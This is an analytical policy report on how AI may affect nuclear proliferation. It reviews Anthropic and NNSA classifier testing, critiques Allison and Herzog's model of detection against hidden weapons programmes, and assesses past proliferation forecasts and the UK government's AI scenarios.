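Anthropic has tested its models for nuclear risk with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether an answer is dangerous. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes a filter that Anthropic and the NNSA built to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

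That number measures how well the filter sorts conversations. A filter can recognise a forbidden question perfectly even if the AI's answer would have been useless, so its accuracy does not help to place AI on the three-level scale. The NNSA's judgements of the answers themselves would help, but neither organisation appears to have published them. The filter also protects only Anthropic's own service and does not run on models that a government has downloaded.

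System cards add little evidence about nuclear risk. Anthropic's summaries of its weapons tests for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 give results only for chemical and biological risks. The absence of a nuclear warning in a system card therefore does not show that a company tested the model and found it harmless.

The record of misuse is just as thin. The seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's 2026 report do not include nuclear weapons. Perhaps nobody tried, or the filter stopped those who did, or Anthropic saw attempts and told only governments. The public cannot tell which is true. Anthropic recently added filters for weapons development and high-yield explosives, but in response to the cases involving conventional weapons.

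Official weapons laboratories are the most likely places to find AI doing relevant design work, and they publicly describe supervising it closely. Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory that ran the Nth Country Experiment, has described an assistant for fusion research in which a human designer states a goal in ordinary language, AI agents prepare and run the simulations, and the designer judges the result. The agents depend on the laboratory's own simulation programs and supercomputers, which a new nuclear state would not get through a chatbot subscription.

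Other experts expect more of this kind of automation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants thought AI could automate parts of nuclear weapons research, especially where laboratories have a lot of data. They saw this as less risky than using AI to support launch decisions, but they were mainly considering accidents in countries that already have arsenals. They also found that testing was lagging behind use, partly because AI developers know little about nuclear operations and policymakers know too little about AI to write precise rules.

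Several important questions about AI and proliferation have no public answer. No published trial appears to have compared people with and without AI on the work of a nuclear weapons programme, even using harmless substitute tasks. There is also no public measure of whether AI can help technicians keep a complicated nuclear plant running. Governments may have studied both in secret, in which case officials with the right clearance could place AI on the scale more confidently than anyone else.

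### How far other evidence carries over

Results from software apply best to the software in a nuclear programme. A government that can get AI to write reliable code for a factory or a bank can probably get it to write control programs, schedules and purchasing systems for a weapons programme. Anthropic's report on cyberattacks shows how much AI can help when a whole job is digital. Individuals and small groups used it to run campaigns against many victims, work that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

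AI could probably do less for weapons production than its record in software suggests, because physical tests are slower. An attacker learns within seconds whether a stolen password works, and can try thousands more. The Yemeni group had to build and fire a rocket to get one test result, and a nuclear programme may wait months to learn whether a plant performs as designed.

Biology, like nuclear work, requires materials and hands-on skill as well as information. The laboratory trial supports the view that AI's knowledge does not easily turn into practical skill, but its participants were beginners who worked at a bench for a short time. A state programme would employ trained engineers for years, and they could ask better questions and learn from mistakes. The trial may therefore understate AI's value to a state. The expert exercise with Mythos 5.2 comes closer to a state's situation because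 its participants could judge the answers.

AI should be weaker on nuclear weapon design than on biology, because biologists publish most of what they know, including detailed methods, while nuclear weapons designers publish very little.

The AI of late 2026 is uneven across the four abilities. When a computer can check the result, it calculates and designs at least as well as a specialist, and it can work unaided for days, sometimes on tasks that would take a person weeks. It has coordinated large software projects, but nobody has publicly shown that it can coordinate work across several branches of engineering. Its ability to give practical advice is the least certain of the four, because the only large trial found no clear benefit and used models that are now old. Of the five scenarios for 2035, those in which AI remains an adviser already seem too modest for software, but they still fairly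 describe what anyone has demonstrated in physical work.

| Level | Evidence for | Evidence against | Direct nuclear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Armed groups already consult chatbots. | Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for 153 novices in a laboratory, though with mid-2025 models and too few people to rule out a moderate one. | The NNSA has tested Claude's answers, but the findings are not public. |
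| Specialist | The Yemeni group in Anthropic's report used Claude in place of software engineers. Experts with Mythos 5.2 did in about two days what graders thought would take 15. | The group's rocket test appears to have failed. No report in the expert exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic's models remain below CB-2. | No public trial or confirmed case. |
| Design team | Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days. Mythos 5.2 solved most of Anthropic's month-long research tasks. | Researchers rejected both results in Kirgis and colleagues' study. METR thinks Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to automate Anthropic's research fully. | Livermore's agents run fusion simulations under a human designer. Any results on weapons work are secret. |

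## What does the published model of AI and hidden nuclear programmes show?

Tests in software and biology give a rough idea of how capable AI is, but they can't show whether secret nuclear programmes will become harder to find. The main published attempt to work this out is a mathematical model by Allison and Herzog (*Risk Analysis*, September 2025). It describes a race between enabling technologies, which make a weapons programme easier to carry out or hide, and detection technologies, which help others find it. Their main result is that a large early investment in detection would remove nearly all of the ten-year risk if AI levels off, about half if it improves steadily, and very little if it improves extremely fast.

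Allison and Herzog call the model a heuristic for structuring thinking about the race, not a tool for prediction. Nobody can measure most of its inputs. The model is still useful because its assumptions are written down and other people can change them, which matters because some of the conclusions depend heavily on a few of those assumptions.

### Two scores and the gap between them

The model gives enabling technology a score P and detection technology a score D. The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is the difference between them:

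RAI = P − D

In 2025, the starting year, P is 20 and D is 50, so the RAI is −30. A negative RAI favours the countries and inspectors looking for secret programmes, while a positive one favours the states hiding them. Allison and Herzog chose these scores, which have no units, to reflect a general view among specialists that detection now has a clear advantage.

The enabling score follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. After t years it is

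P = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where 120 is the ceiling, which stands for physical limits, and g is the growth rate. The three AI paths differ only in g. The scores in the last two columns of the table are arithmetic from the equation.

| AI path | Doubling time | g, per year | What the doubling time is meant to match | P after 3 years | P after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 0.23 | The spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images | 34 | 80 |
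| Disruptive | 25 months | 0.33 | Computer chips, and the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models | 42 | 101 |
| Transformative | 7 months | 1.19 | The fastest-growing AI abilities in 2025 | 105 | 120 |

In the Limited scenario, AI plateaus at the level of a capable graduate student. In the Disruptive scenario, each new generation of models is notably better at programming, simulation and design. In the Transformative scenario, AI systems help build their successors, and progress stays nearly exponential until it reaches physical limits.

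The doubling times describe growth without a ceiling. With the ceiling, the Limited score takes four years to double from 20 to 40, and the Transformative score takes about nine months.

Detection improves in steps. On the baseline path, D rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 in year 7, reaching 59. Allison and Herzog compare these steps to the earlier arrival of environmental sampling and of routine high-resolution satellite images. Under the alternative, a crash programme they call a "moonshot", D rises by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, reaching 82. The upgrades might include AI-assisted monitoring or a fleet of heat-sensing satellites.

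### From the gap to a number of hidden programmes

The next equation turns the gap into the chance that others detect an attempt:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.1 keeps the chance of detection from falling below 10%, however good the hiding gets. The 0.4 sets how quickly that chance falls as the RAI rises. The moonshot raises the 0.4 to 0.6, because Allison and Herzog assume that combining sensors better would make detection more sensitive to a technological lead.

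At the baseline setting, detectors catch about 89% of attempts when they lead by five points, 55% when the scores are equal, and 21% when they trail by five points. Most of the change in the detection rate therefore happens when the scores are within five points of each other.

Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret weapons programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection gives the expected number of undetected attempts at each moment. Adding these up over ten years gives R(10), the expected number per decade. It can be above 1, so it is not a probability. Assuming that attempts occur independently, the probability of at least one undetected attempt is

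1 − e^(−R(10))

For example, an R(10) of 0.40 gives a probability of 33%.

States might also make more attempts if they believe they can get away with it. Allison and Herzog call this opportunism and model it by letting the attempt rate rise with the RAI:

attempts per year = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40)))]

When detection is far ahead, the second term in the brackets is close to zero and the rate stays at 0.05. When enabling technology is very far ahead, the rate approaches 0.20, four times as high. The higher rate reflects the idea that two or three states that had held back might start programmes, partly because they suspect their rivals of doing so. Allison and Herzog say they chose these values for plausibility and had no precedent to base them on.

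### The results

The table gives the published R(10) for each combination, with the probability of at least one undetected attempt in brackets.

| AI path | Baseline detection | Moonshot | Baseline detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
| Disruptive | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
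| Transformative | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

Without opportunism, the moonshot cuts R(10) by 98% for Limited AI, 49% for Disruptive AI and 2.5% for Transformative AI. Allison and Herzog argue that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. Once g exceeds about 1 (a doubling time below roughly eight months), they expect more from limiting the spread of the technology or giving states fewer reasons to want weapons than from better detection. The model does not include costs, so it cannot show which policy would be most cost-effective.

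### What drives the results

Without opportunism, the results depend almost entirely on when the enabling score overtakes the detection score. Before then, nearly every attempt is detected. Afterwards, the chance of detection soon falls to its 10% minimum, so each remaining year adds about 0.045 undetected attempts (0.05 attempts per year × a 0.9 chance of going undetected). This simplified calculation, based on the published equations, closely reproduces the published results.

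| Combination | Year in which P overtakes D (arithmetic) | Years left in the decade | Years left × 0.045 | Published R(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, baseline detection | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive, baseline detection | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative, baseline detection | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Limited, moonshot | 10.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive, moonshot | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
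| Transformative, moonshot | 1.4 | 8.6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The moonshot delays the crossing by about four years on the Limited path, nearly three on the Disruptive path and four months on the Transformative path. It does not keep detection ahead permanently on any of them.

That matters most for the near-zero result. Allison and Herzog write that with Limited AI and the moonshot, the crossing time goes to infinity. But under their equation, the scores cross about four months after the decade ends, unless there is another upgrade. By the end of year 10, detection leads by only two points and misses about one attempt in five. This arithmetic for Limited AI shows that a longer horizon changes the result considerably.

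| Horizon | R with baseline detection | R with moonshot | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.17 | 0.003 | 98% |
| 15 years | 0.39 | 0.21 | 47% |
| 20 years | 0.62 | 0.43 | 30% |

The 20-year row shows that the 98% depends on how many years the calculation covers. Even on the slowest AI path, a single burst of investment postpones the problem, so detection has to keep improving to stay ahead. The row is too pessimistic as a forecast, because no government would stop improving its detectors after year 6.

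Faster AI makes little difference to R(10). If the doubling time were four months instead of seven, the crossing would come at about seven months instead of about 13, but R(10) would rise only from 0.40 to 0.42. Even if enabling technology were far ahead from the first day, R(10) could not exceed 0.45 without opportunism. With a four-month doubling time, the moonshot would achieve nothing, because P would already be at 74 when the first upgrade raised D to 62.

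The ceiling on the enabling score is another assumption that favours the pessimistic result. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings between 100 and 140, all well above the moonshot's best detection score of 82. Enabling technology therefore always overtakes detection eventually, and only the timing varies. Someone who believes that physical limits matter more might choose a lower ceiling. With a ceiling of 80, R(10) for Transformative AI with the moonshot works out at about 0.22, down from 0.39. It doesn't fall further because P still exceeds D for several years before the last upgrade, and detection then leads by only two points.

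### Opportunism changes the fork

If the attempt rate stays fixed, the moonshot appears to make almost no difference against Transformative AI. If states respond to their chances of escaping detection, however, it lowers R(10) from 1.44 to 0.90. This reduction of more than half an undetected attempt per decade is the largest absolute reduction in the results. The moonshot cannot restore good detection in this case, but it narrows the gap in detection, so fewer states are tempted to try.

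Once opportunism is included, the moonshot lowers the probability of at least one undetected attempt by a similar amount on all three paths: about 15 percentage points for Limited AI, 18 for Disruptive AI and 17 for Transformative AI. Allison and Herzog are right that a 59% chance would remain on the fastest path, which few governments would accept. But by this measure, lowering the chance of a hidden programme from 76% to 59% is still worth about as much as lowering it from 16% to nearly zero.

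The paper's claim that risk compounds faster than people expect also depends on opportunism. It points out that AI growth is 43% faster on the Disruptive path than on the Limited path, and that this raises the ten-year probability by nearly 90%, from 16% to 30%. The 30% includes opportunism; without it, the probability rises to 23%, roughly in proportion to the faster growth.

How strongly states would respond is a political question, and there is hardly any evidence about it. Before responding, a leader would have to notice the technological gap, believe it will last and decide that a bomb is worth the remaining danger. The model represents all of this with three chosen numbers.

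### Errors and inconsistencies in the paper

The model was peer reviewed. Herzog (2025), in *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*, reports that the Society for Risk Analysis, whose journal published the paper, gave it one of its best paper awards for the year. As of November 2026, there appears to be no published reply or independent reproduction. Checking the paper against its own equations reveals several problems, but none changes the order of the three AI paths.

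The most visible problem is a sign error in the detection equation. The paper gives the equation twice, first without the 10% floor and then with it, and the RAI has opposite signs in the two versions. In the first version, detection becomes more likely as the hiding state pulls ahead, which is the reverse of what the text describes. That version would also make Transformative AI the safest path, because detection would fail only before the crossing. The published results fit the second version, so the first is probably a writing error.

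The effect of the floor matters more, because Allison and Herzog recommend raising it. They write that a floor of 15% instead of 10% would halve R(10) on the Transformative path. But in their equation, this change only scales down the chance of escaping, from at most 90% to at most 85%, so R(10) falls by about 6% on every path, with or without opportunism. This arithmetic is consistent with another passage in the paper, which reports that lowering the floor from 25% to 5% raises R(10) by about a quarter. A higher floor is still useful, but it reduces R(10) by much less than half.

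The figures for opportunism do not follow from the stated equation either. The 0.1 in that equation sets how sharply the attempt rate responds to the RAI. Summing the equation in small steps gives these approximate results for baseline detection.

| AI path | Published R(10) | Arithmetic with the stated 0.1 | Arithmetic with 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Disruptive | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
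| Transformative | 1.44 | 1.34 | 1.43 |

A value of 0.2 also comes close to the published moonshot figures, so Allison and Herzog may have used it in their calculations. Only their code could show whether they did. The paper also reports that the attempt rate doubles at an RAI of about 45, but under the stated equation it doubles at 33.

The paper also contradicts itself about how much opportunism matters. It reports that raising the maximum boost from 1 to 5 more than doubles R(10) on all three AI paths. But its results show that opportunism has no effect on the Limited path, so a larger boost should change almost nothing there. By arithmetic, the claim holds only for Transformative AI, where R(10) rises from about 0.7 to about 2.0.

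The paper's table of "elasticities" is meant to show the percentage change in ten-year risk when the RAI is one point higher throughout the decade. The values are actually the relative differences between each case and Disruptive AI with baseline detection. For example, Transformative AI has an R(10) of 0.403, which is 54% above 0.261, and its listed "elasticity" is 0.543. In the model, a one-point shift changes the risk by about 4% for Limited AI, 2% for Disruptive AI and 0.3% for Transformative AI. These figures do support the paper's claim that small improvements in detection matter more when AI advances slowly.

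### How much rests on the starting values

The starting lead of 30 points is probably the most important number in the model. Allison and Herzog report that their results are stable if this lead changes by 20%. That holds for the order of the paths but not for the size of the risk. On the Limited path, starting P at 26 instead of 20 moves the crossing from year 6.3 to year 4.9 and raises R(10) from 0.17 to about 0.23. Starting P at 14 lowers R(10) to about 0.06.

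A 30-point lead also implies that detection today is almost perfect, with a hidden programme having less than one chance in 100,000 of escaping it. Allison and Herzog say they set the slope of the detection curve to match the IAEA's standard of about 90% detection for significant diversions of nuclear material, and they infer a similar figure for undeclared enrichment. But in their equation, a 90% chance of detection corresponds to a lead of about five points. If the race started with that lead, enabling technology would overtake detection within a year even on the Limited path, R(10) would be about 0.4, and nearly all the difference between Limited and Transformative AI would disappear.

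Neither starting point is clearly right. The IAEA's figure is inspectors' target for detecting material missing from civilian facilities, which is a different problem from finding an undeclared plant. Intelligence agencies may do better or worse, and they don't publish their success rates. The model's ranking of the AI paths therefore depends on detection having a comfortable lead now, which many specialists believe but nobody has measured.

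The attempt rate has a similar weakness. Allison and Herzog get 0.05 a year by assuming that each of ten capable states has a 0.5% chance of an attempt each year. They also defend it with their count of discovered programmes, which gives about 0.06 a year without the two older cases. But this is the rate at which programmes were discovered, not attempted. If the world had found only half of them, the true rate would be about 0.12. Without opportunism, R(10) is proportional to the attempt rate, so doubling the rate would double every figure.

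This count is consistent with the model's near-perfect detection at the start, which would have let almost no programmes escape, but it is not independent evidence that detection was that good. A planner who doubts that the world has found nearly every programme should both raise the attempt rate and lower the initial detection lead, and each change increases the risk.

### What the scores leave out

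The enabling score combines how easy it is to build a weapon with how easy it is to hide the work, though the two can change separately. Allison and Herzog define P as a state's ability to evade detection, but they base its growth mainly on the general progress of AI. An AI that designs a weapon in a week doesn't necessarily make a large enrichment plant less visible. In the "guarded design team" scenario for 2035, AI is extremely capable and detection still keeps pace. The model can represent that only by giving such an AI a low enabling score that has little to do with its capability.

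The model uses the same detection scores on all three AI paths, even though the paper describes several ways in which AI might help inspectors, such as analysing satellite images, trade records and signals from remote sensors. If Transformative AI improved detection as well, the gap would grow more slowly than the model assumes. Only a very large improvement would prevent a crossing, because P reaches 105 by year 3, when the moonshot has brought D to only 72. Political obstacles to using new tools are a good reason to assume a delay, but they don't explain why faster AI should bring no gain in detection at all over ten years.

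The model also simplifies time. The chance of detection depends only on the gap at the moment of the attempt, whereas a real weapons programme lasts for years and others can discover it at any stage. A state that starts secretly in year 2 may still be building when the upgrades of years 3 and 6 arrive, and it may also benefit from improvements in enabling technology. A model that followed each programme over several years could therefore give higher or lower figures, depending on which side improved faster.

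The model also has no stage at which a programme fails for technical or political reasons, although many real programmes have. R(10) measures how many programmes escape discovery, and the number of new nuclear states would be smaller. The model also misses one way AI could matter, because an AI that helped programmes succeed without hiding them would increase proliferation but leave R(10) unchanged.

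The model's results are hard to test because its scores are abstract. On the Transformative path, enabling technology overtakes detection about 13 months after the 2025 starting point, so the crossing may already have happened. No observation could confirm or rule this out, because nobody has defined what a score of 50 means in the real world. A useful next step would be to tie the scores to measurable quantities, such as how often a trial inspection finds a simulated secret facility.

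Allison and Herzog acknowledge several of these limits. They say they left out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics to isolate the effect of technology, and that real decisions to seek a bomb are not independent of each other. They also suggest combining the model with others that simulate how states react to one another. Their browser version lets readers change the main assumptions. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility*, call that version "a conceptual framework, not a forecast", and that description also fits the percentages in the paper. The result that holds under most changes to the assumptions is that detection upgrades help most before enabling technology catches up, and their benefit runs out unless more upgrades follow.

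## How have earlier proliferation forecasts and scenario sets fared?

Nobody can yet check Allison and Herzog's figures against events, because the ten years they cover began only in 2025. Most older forecasts have failed. Since the 1950s, forecasters have usually expected many more nuclear-armed states than the nine that exist today. AI scenarios have a much shorter record, but the UK government has already had to rewrite one set, and the changes show which parts went out of date first.

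### Sixty years of counting

The most famous warning came from President John F. Kennedy in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons. Logan, an analyst at the Cato Institute, an American think tank, quotes him as fearing ten nuclear powers by 1970 and "fifteen or twenty" by 1975. By the usual count, there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, after China, Israel and India had joined the original four. Kennedy's lower figure for 1975 implied nearly one new nuclear state a year, but the actual rate was one every four years. Of today's nine nuclear states, only Pakistan and North Korea acquired weapons after 1975.

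Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of such forecasts and found that most were too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts. The table compares some of these forecasts with what happened. The last column includes South Africa, which built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. National Intelligence Estimates are joint assessments by the US intelligence agencies.

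| Forecast | What it said | Countries it named that later built weapons |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden could produce weapons within ten years | France |
| National Planning Association, a US research group, 1960 | Twelve countries could produce weapons within five years | China, France, India |
| US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, February 1963 | At least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within ten years | China, India, Israel, South Africa |
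| National Intelligence Estimate, 1966 | India could build a bomb within several years; Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa would take longer and need outside help | India, Pakistan, South Africa |
| Leonard Beaton, a British writer on strategy, 1966 | There could be 32 nuclear states by 1995, including 24 newcomers that he named | Pakistan, South Africa |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), 1975 | Ten more countries had both the potential and the incentive to build nuclear explosives | Pakistan, South Africa |

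Some of these lists named only countries that could build a bomb. A 1960 US estimate listed seven countries, including Italy and Norway, that would have the ability but showed no interest in building one. Such a list is a bad forecast only if it is read as a prediction that every country able to build a bomb will do so.

The 1966 intelligence estimate did best, since three of the four countries it named eventually built weapons. But its timing was wrong. US analysts expected India's first test in 1967, and it came in 1974.

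Forecasters tended to be pessimistic, but they still had unpleasant surprises. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, a US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. In 1957, the agencies thought China would need more than ten years to build a bomb, but it took seven. The CIA's 1975 list omitted North Korea, the most recent country to acquire the bomb. A planner who dismissed every new warning because the old ones were exaggerated would have missed these cases.

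The record is also less exact than the table suggests. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, point out that the dates when nuclear programmes began and finished are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether other plausible dates would change their findings. Israel has never announced a test, for example, and India waited 24 years after its first explosion before declaring itself a nuclear-armed state. A forecast's error can therefore differ by a few years depending on which dates are used.

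### Ability without motive

Yusuf blames the excessive early forecasts partly on an assumption that technology drives proliferation. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey claimed that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Canada had probably been able to make them since 1957 but had not done so.

The National Planning Association's study rated countries on measures of technical and industrial strength. It was the most systematic forecast of its time, and Yusuf found almost no other that explained its basis. That explanation makes the study's error easy to find. Industrial strength is a poor indicator of whether a government wants a bomb, and nine of the twelve countries the study considered capable never built one.

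Two years later, Beaton and the science writer John Maddox assessed the technical ability and political mood of ten countries. They estimated that all ten would be able to build a bomb by about 1971. Their political notes were a much better guide to which countries would build one. They described China as favouring nuclear weapons and India and Israel as creating an option to build them, and these three later did. They wrote that West Germany also favoured nuclear weapons but was seeking an arrangement with its allies. Despite what they had noted about India and Israel, they expected both to hold back. After China's test in 1964, Beaton abandoned his optimism and projected 32 nuclear states, a figure that Yusuf considers little more than conjecture.

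McNamara's private memorandum to Kennedy also rated countries' motivation to acquire nuclear weapons as high for China, moderate to high for Israel, moderate for West Germany, and low or unclear for most others. When Kennedy warned the public a month later, he gave the numbers without these distinctions.

Alliances partly explain why some countries on McNamara's list built nuclear weapons and others didn't. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never built a bomb, and the United States had promised to defend all of them except Sweden. None of the four that did build weapons had a defence treaty with the United States. Eight countries are too few to prove the point, but Arms Control Wonk's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) likewise finds dire predictions least convincing for countries with close American ties. In 1960, US intelligence also expected European governments to hold back as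 long as they could rely on American protection.

*Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that a major reason nuclear weapons spread so slowly is that most countries considered them a waste of money and scientific talent.

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the word "proliferation" misleads experts. It comes from biology, where cells multiply without deciding to, so it makes the spread of weapons seem automatic. He also argues that experts remember the countries that surprised them by building a bomb and forget those that surprised them by giving one up. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence agencies remained suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work. When no nuclear weapons turned up in Iraq in 2003, experts first suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria or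 destroyed them just before the invasion. These reactions suggest that experts were slow to accept good news, though it would be hard to show that a metaphor caused them.

More recent research has not solved the problem of motives. According to Montgomery and Sagan, academic studies of proliferation overlook prestige and the power of bureaucracies, and often use poor proxies for things that are hard to measure. A scientific institute that wants a larger budget may push for a bomb even when the country's security does not require one, and a study based on industrial output and hostile neighbours would miss this.

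Allison and Herzog assume that capable states rarely try to build a bomb, so they avoid the crudest form of the earlier forecasts' mistake. But under their opportunism assumption, a technological lead can tempt more of these states to try. The historical record is a reason to doubt that assumption, but it does not refute it, because the earlier forecasts were about the ability to build a bomb, and a better chance of hiding one might tempt leaders more than that ability did.

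### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

Kennedy qualified his warning with "unless we are successful". He was arguing for action, and the United States signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests later in 1963, helped negotiate the NPT and promised to defend allies that might otherwise have wanted their own weapons. Yusuf finds that the forecasts had a lasting influence on American policy in the years before the NPT. In the 1970s, American pressure also helped stop secret weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan, both on the CIA's 1975 list. The political scientist Nicholas Miller asked in the subtitle of a 2014 article whether the fear of nuclear dominoes had been "a self-defeating prophecy".

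This defends Kennedy well, because he said what his forecast depended on. It works less well for Beaton's 32 nuclear states or for any list that included Canada, which needed no American pressure to forgo nuclear weapons. Nor does it explain why pessimism continued after the NPT entered into force in 1970. In 1975, the CIA still thought the most realistic policy was to delay and space out the emergence of new nuclear states. Yusuf also notes periods when American policy seemed to conflict with the secret forecasts, so warnings cannot explain why every country that stayed non-nuclear did so.

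If forecasters could use this defence after every failed forecast, nobody could ever show they were wrong. They can avoid the problem by stating in advance what they expect with and without a particular policy, as Allison and Herzog do when they run their model with and without a crash programme in detection.

### Technologies that were supposed to spread the bomb

Civilian nuclear power has been forecasters' longest-standing worry because it gives a country trained engineers and some of the equipment needed to make weapons. One expert Yusuf cites described countries with sensitive civilian materials as a "screwdriver's turn" from a weapon. About thirty countries now operate nuclear power stations, and seven of them have nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons without having any power stations.

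Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that although a nuclear energy programme makes a country more able to build a bomb, it also draws attention to secret weapons work and makes sanctions more painful, because the country has more to lose. Commercial AI that runs on a company's computers may similarly help weapons developers while making them easier to detect. Anthropic, for example, detected the Yemeni rocket developers. Outsiders can't see how a government uses a model it has downloaded.

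In 2015, Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* that 3D printing could make nuclear programmes easier to carry out and hide. Manufacturers have widely adopted the technology, but eleven years later there are still nine nuclear-armed states, and no publicly known weapons programme appears to have depended on 3D printing. The warning could still prove right, because a secret programme can take more than ten years, and Allison and Herzog expect more from 3D printing once AI can guide it.

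Worry about the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, proved justified. By 1960 the United States was concerned enough to persuade West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their centrifuge research secret. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used centrifuges to become a nuclear-armed state. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The technology mattered because these governments already wanted a weapons option and were willing to work on it for years.

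### How the UK's AI scenarios aged

GO-Science developed its 2023 scenarios quickly and warned that some parts might soon become dated. It published them in April 2025, when several of the "turning points" set for 2025 in the scenarios were already due. A new edition followed in June 2026.

GO-Science reviewed its original five uncertainties, from AI capability to international cooperation, and decided that they still covered the main ones. It made job losses a separate sixth uncertainty, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It also moved shortages of computing power and data from the uncertainty about access to the one about capability, which they affect more directly. It rewrote all the evidence and all the stories. GO-Science kept the basic framework through three years of rapid change, but its review was not an independent test, since an organisation has reasons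 to keep its own framework.

The lowest scenario, GO-Science's "AI Disappoints", has proved the least accurate. In the original version, an "AI bust" in 2025 drives away investors and causes a brief financial crisis. In 2030, AI systems still struggle with multi-step tasks, and few organisations can use even partly autonomous agents. In reality, according to the 2026 edition, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. By 2026, AI agents could already do more than the scenario described for 2030.

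The scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" also got the sequence wrong. In it, open-source developers surprise the large companies in the late 2020s by building the first highly capable agents. But the large companies were already selling such agents by 2025. GO-Science has since merged the scenario into a new one called "Take-Off".

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes listed by GO-Science |
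|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access raised from 1 to 2, adoption lowered from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability lowered from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety lowered from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Merged because the two overlapped |
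| None | Augmented Growth | Added to balance risks with opportunities |

Open Frontier's AI is much stronger than the AI in the scenario it replaced, even though its capability score fell from 3 to 1. GO-Science defines each score relative to the present, and in the 2026 edition a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially more capable than that year's systems. The scores are approximate. GO-Science's list of changes gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.

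A planner who relied on such scores could report that the "low" scenario still held even as AI improved, because the standard for "low" would rise too. The three-level scale of adviser, specialist and design team avoids this problem because its conditions are fixed.

Slow Burn has a better chance of describing 2030 than AI Disappoints, but part of it already looks too modest. In this scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Mythos 5.2 has already completed research tasks worth about a month of work. The scenario's other limits still match the evidence. Its AI is weak at open-ended work and needs occasional human help, and its robots do only repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories. For the scenario to describe 2030 accurately, software progress would have to slow sharply soon, while robots would only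 have to improve slowly. Robots matter more than software to proliferation planners because they affect how hard it is to produce material and parts.

GO-Science has also kept the investment crash but moved it from 2025 to 2028. The change is reasonable, since markets do crash and nobody can predict when. But if a later edition postpones the crash again, readers could fairly ask what evidence would lead GO-Science to drop it.

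Some users of scenario sets have stopped considering scenarios in which AI has low capability. The UK's health department assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three most advanced scenarios, because it wanted to know how the health service should manage such AI. A government deciding on a nuclear detection programme would be unwise to copy this, because it would leave out the plateau and locked gates scenarios, in which AI changes little.

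### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

GO-Science reports that departments across the UK government have used its scenarios, but this does not show that the scenarios improved their decisions. Experiments on scenario planning have mostly involved business problems, and their results are mixed.

Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) is the best-known early study. He had students build scenarios and found that they then gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This shows a change in their beliefs, but doesn't show whether they would act differently.

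*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) tested judgments that were closer to real decisions. In field experiments, people who worked in freight transport judged possible long-term investments before and after considering them in scenarios. The exercise did not make them more or less confident overall. They thought better of an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had considered and worse of it if it was not. They also came to prefer more flexible investments.

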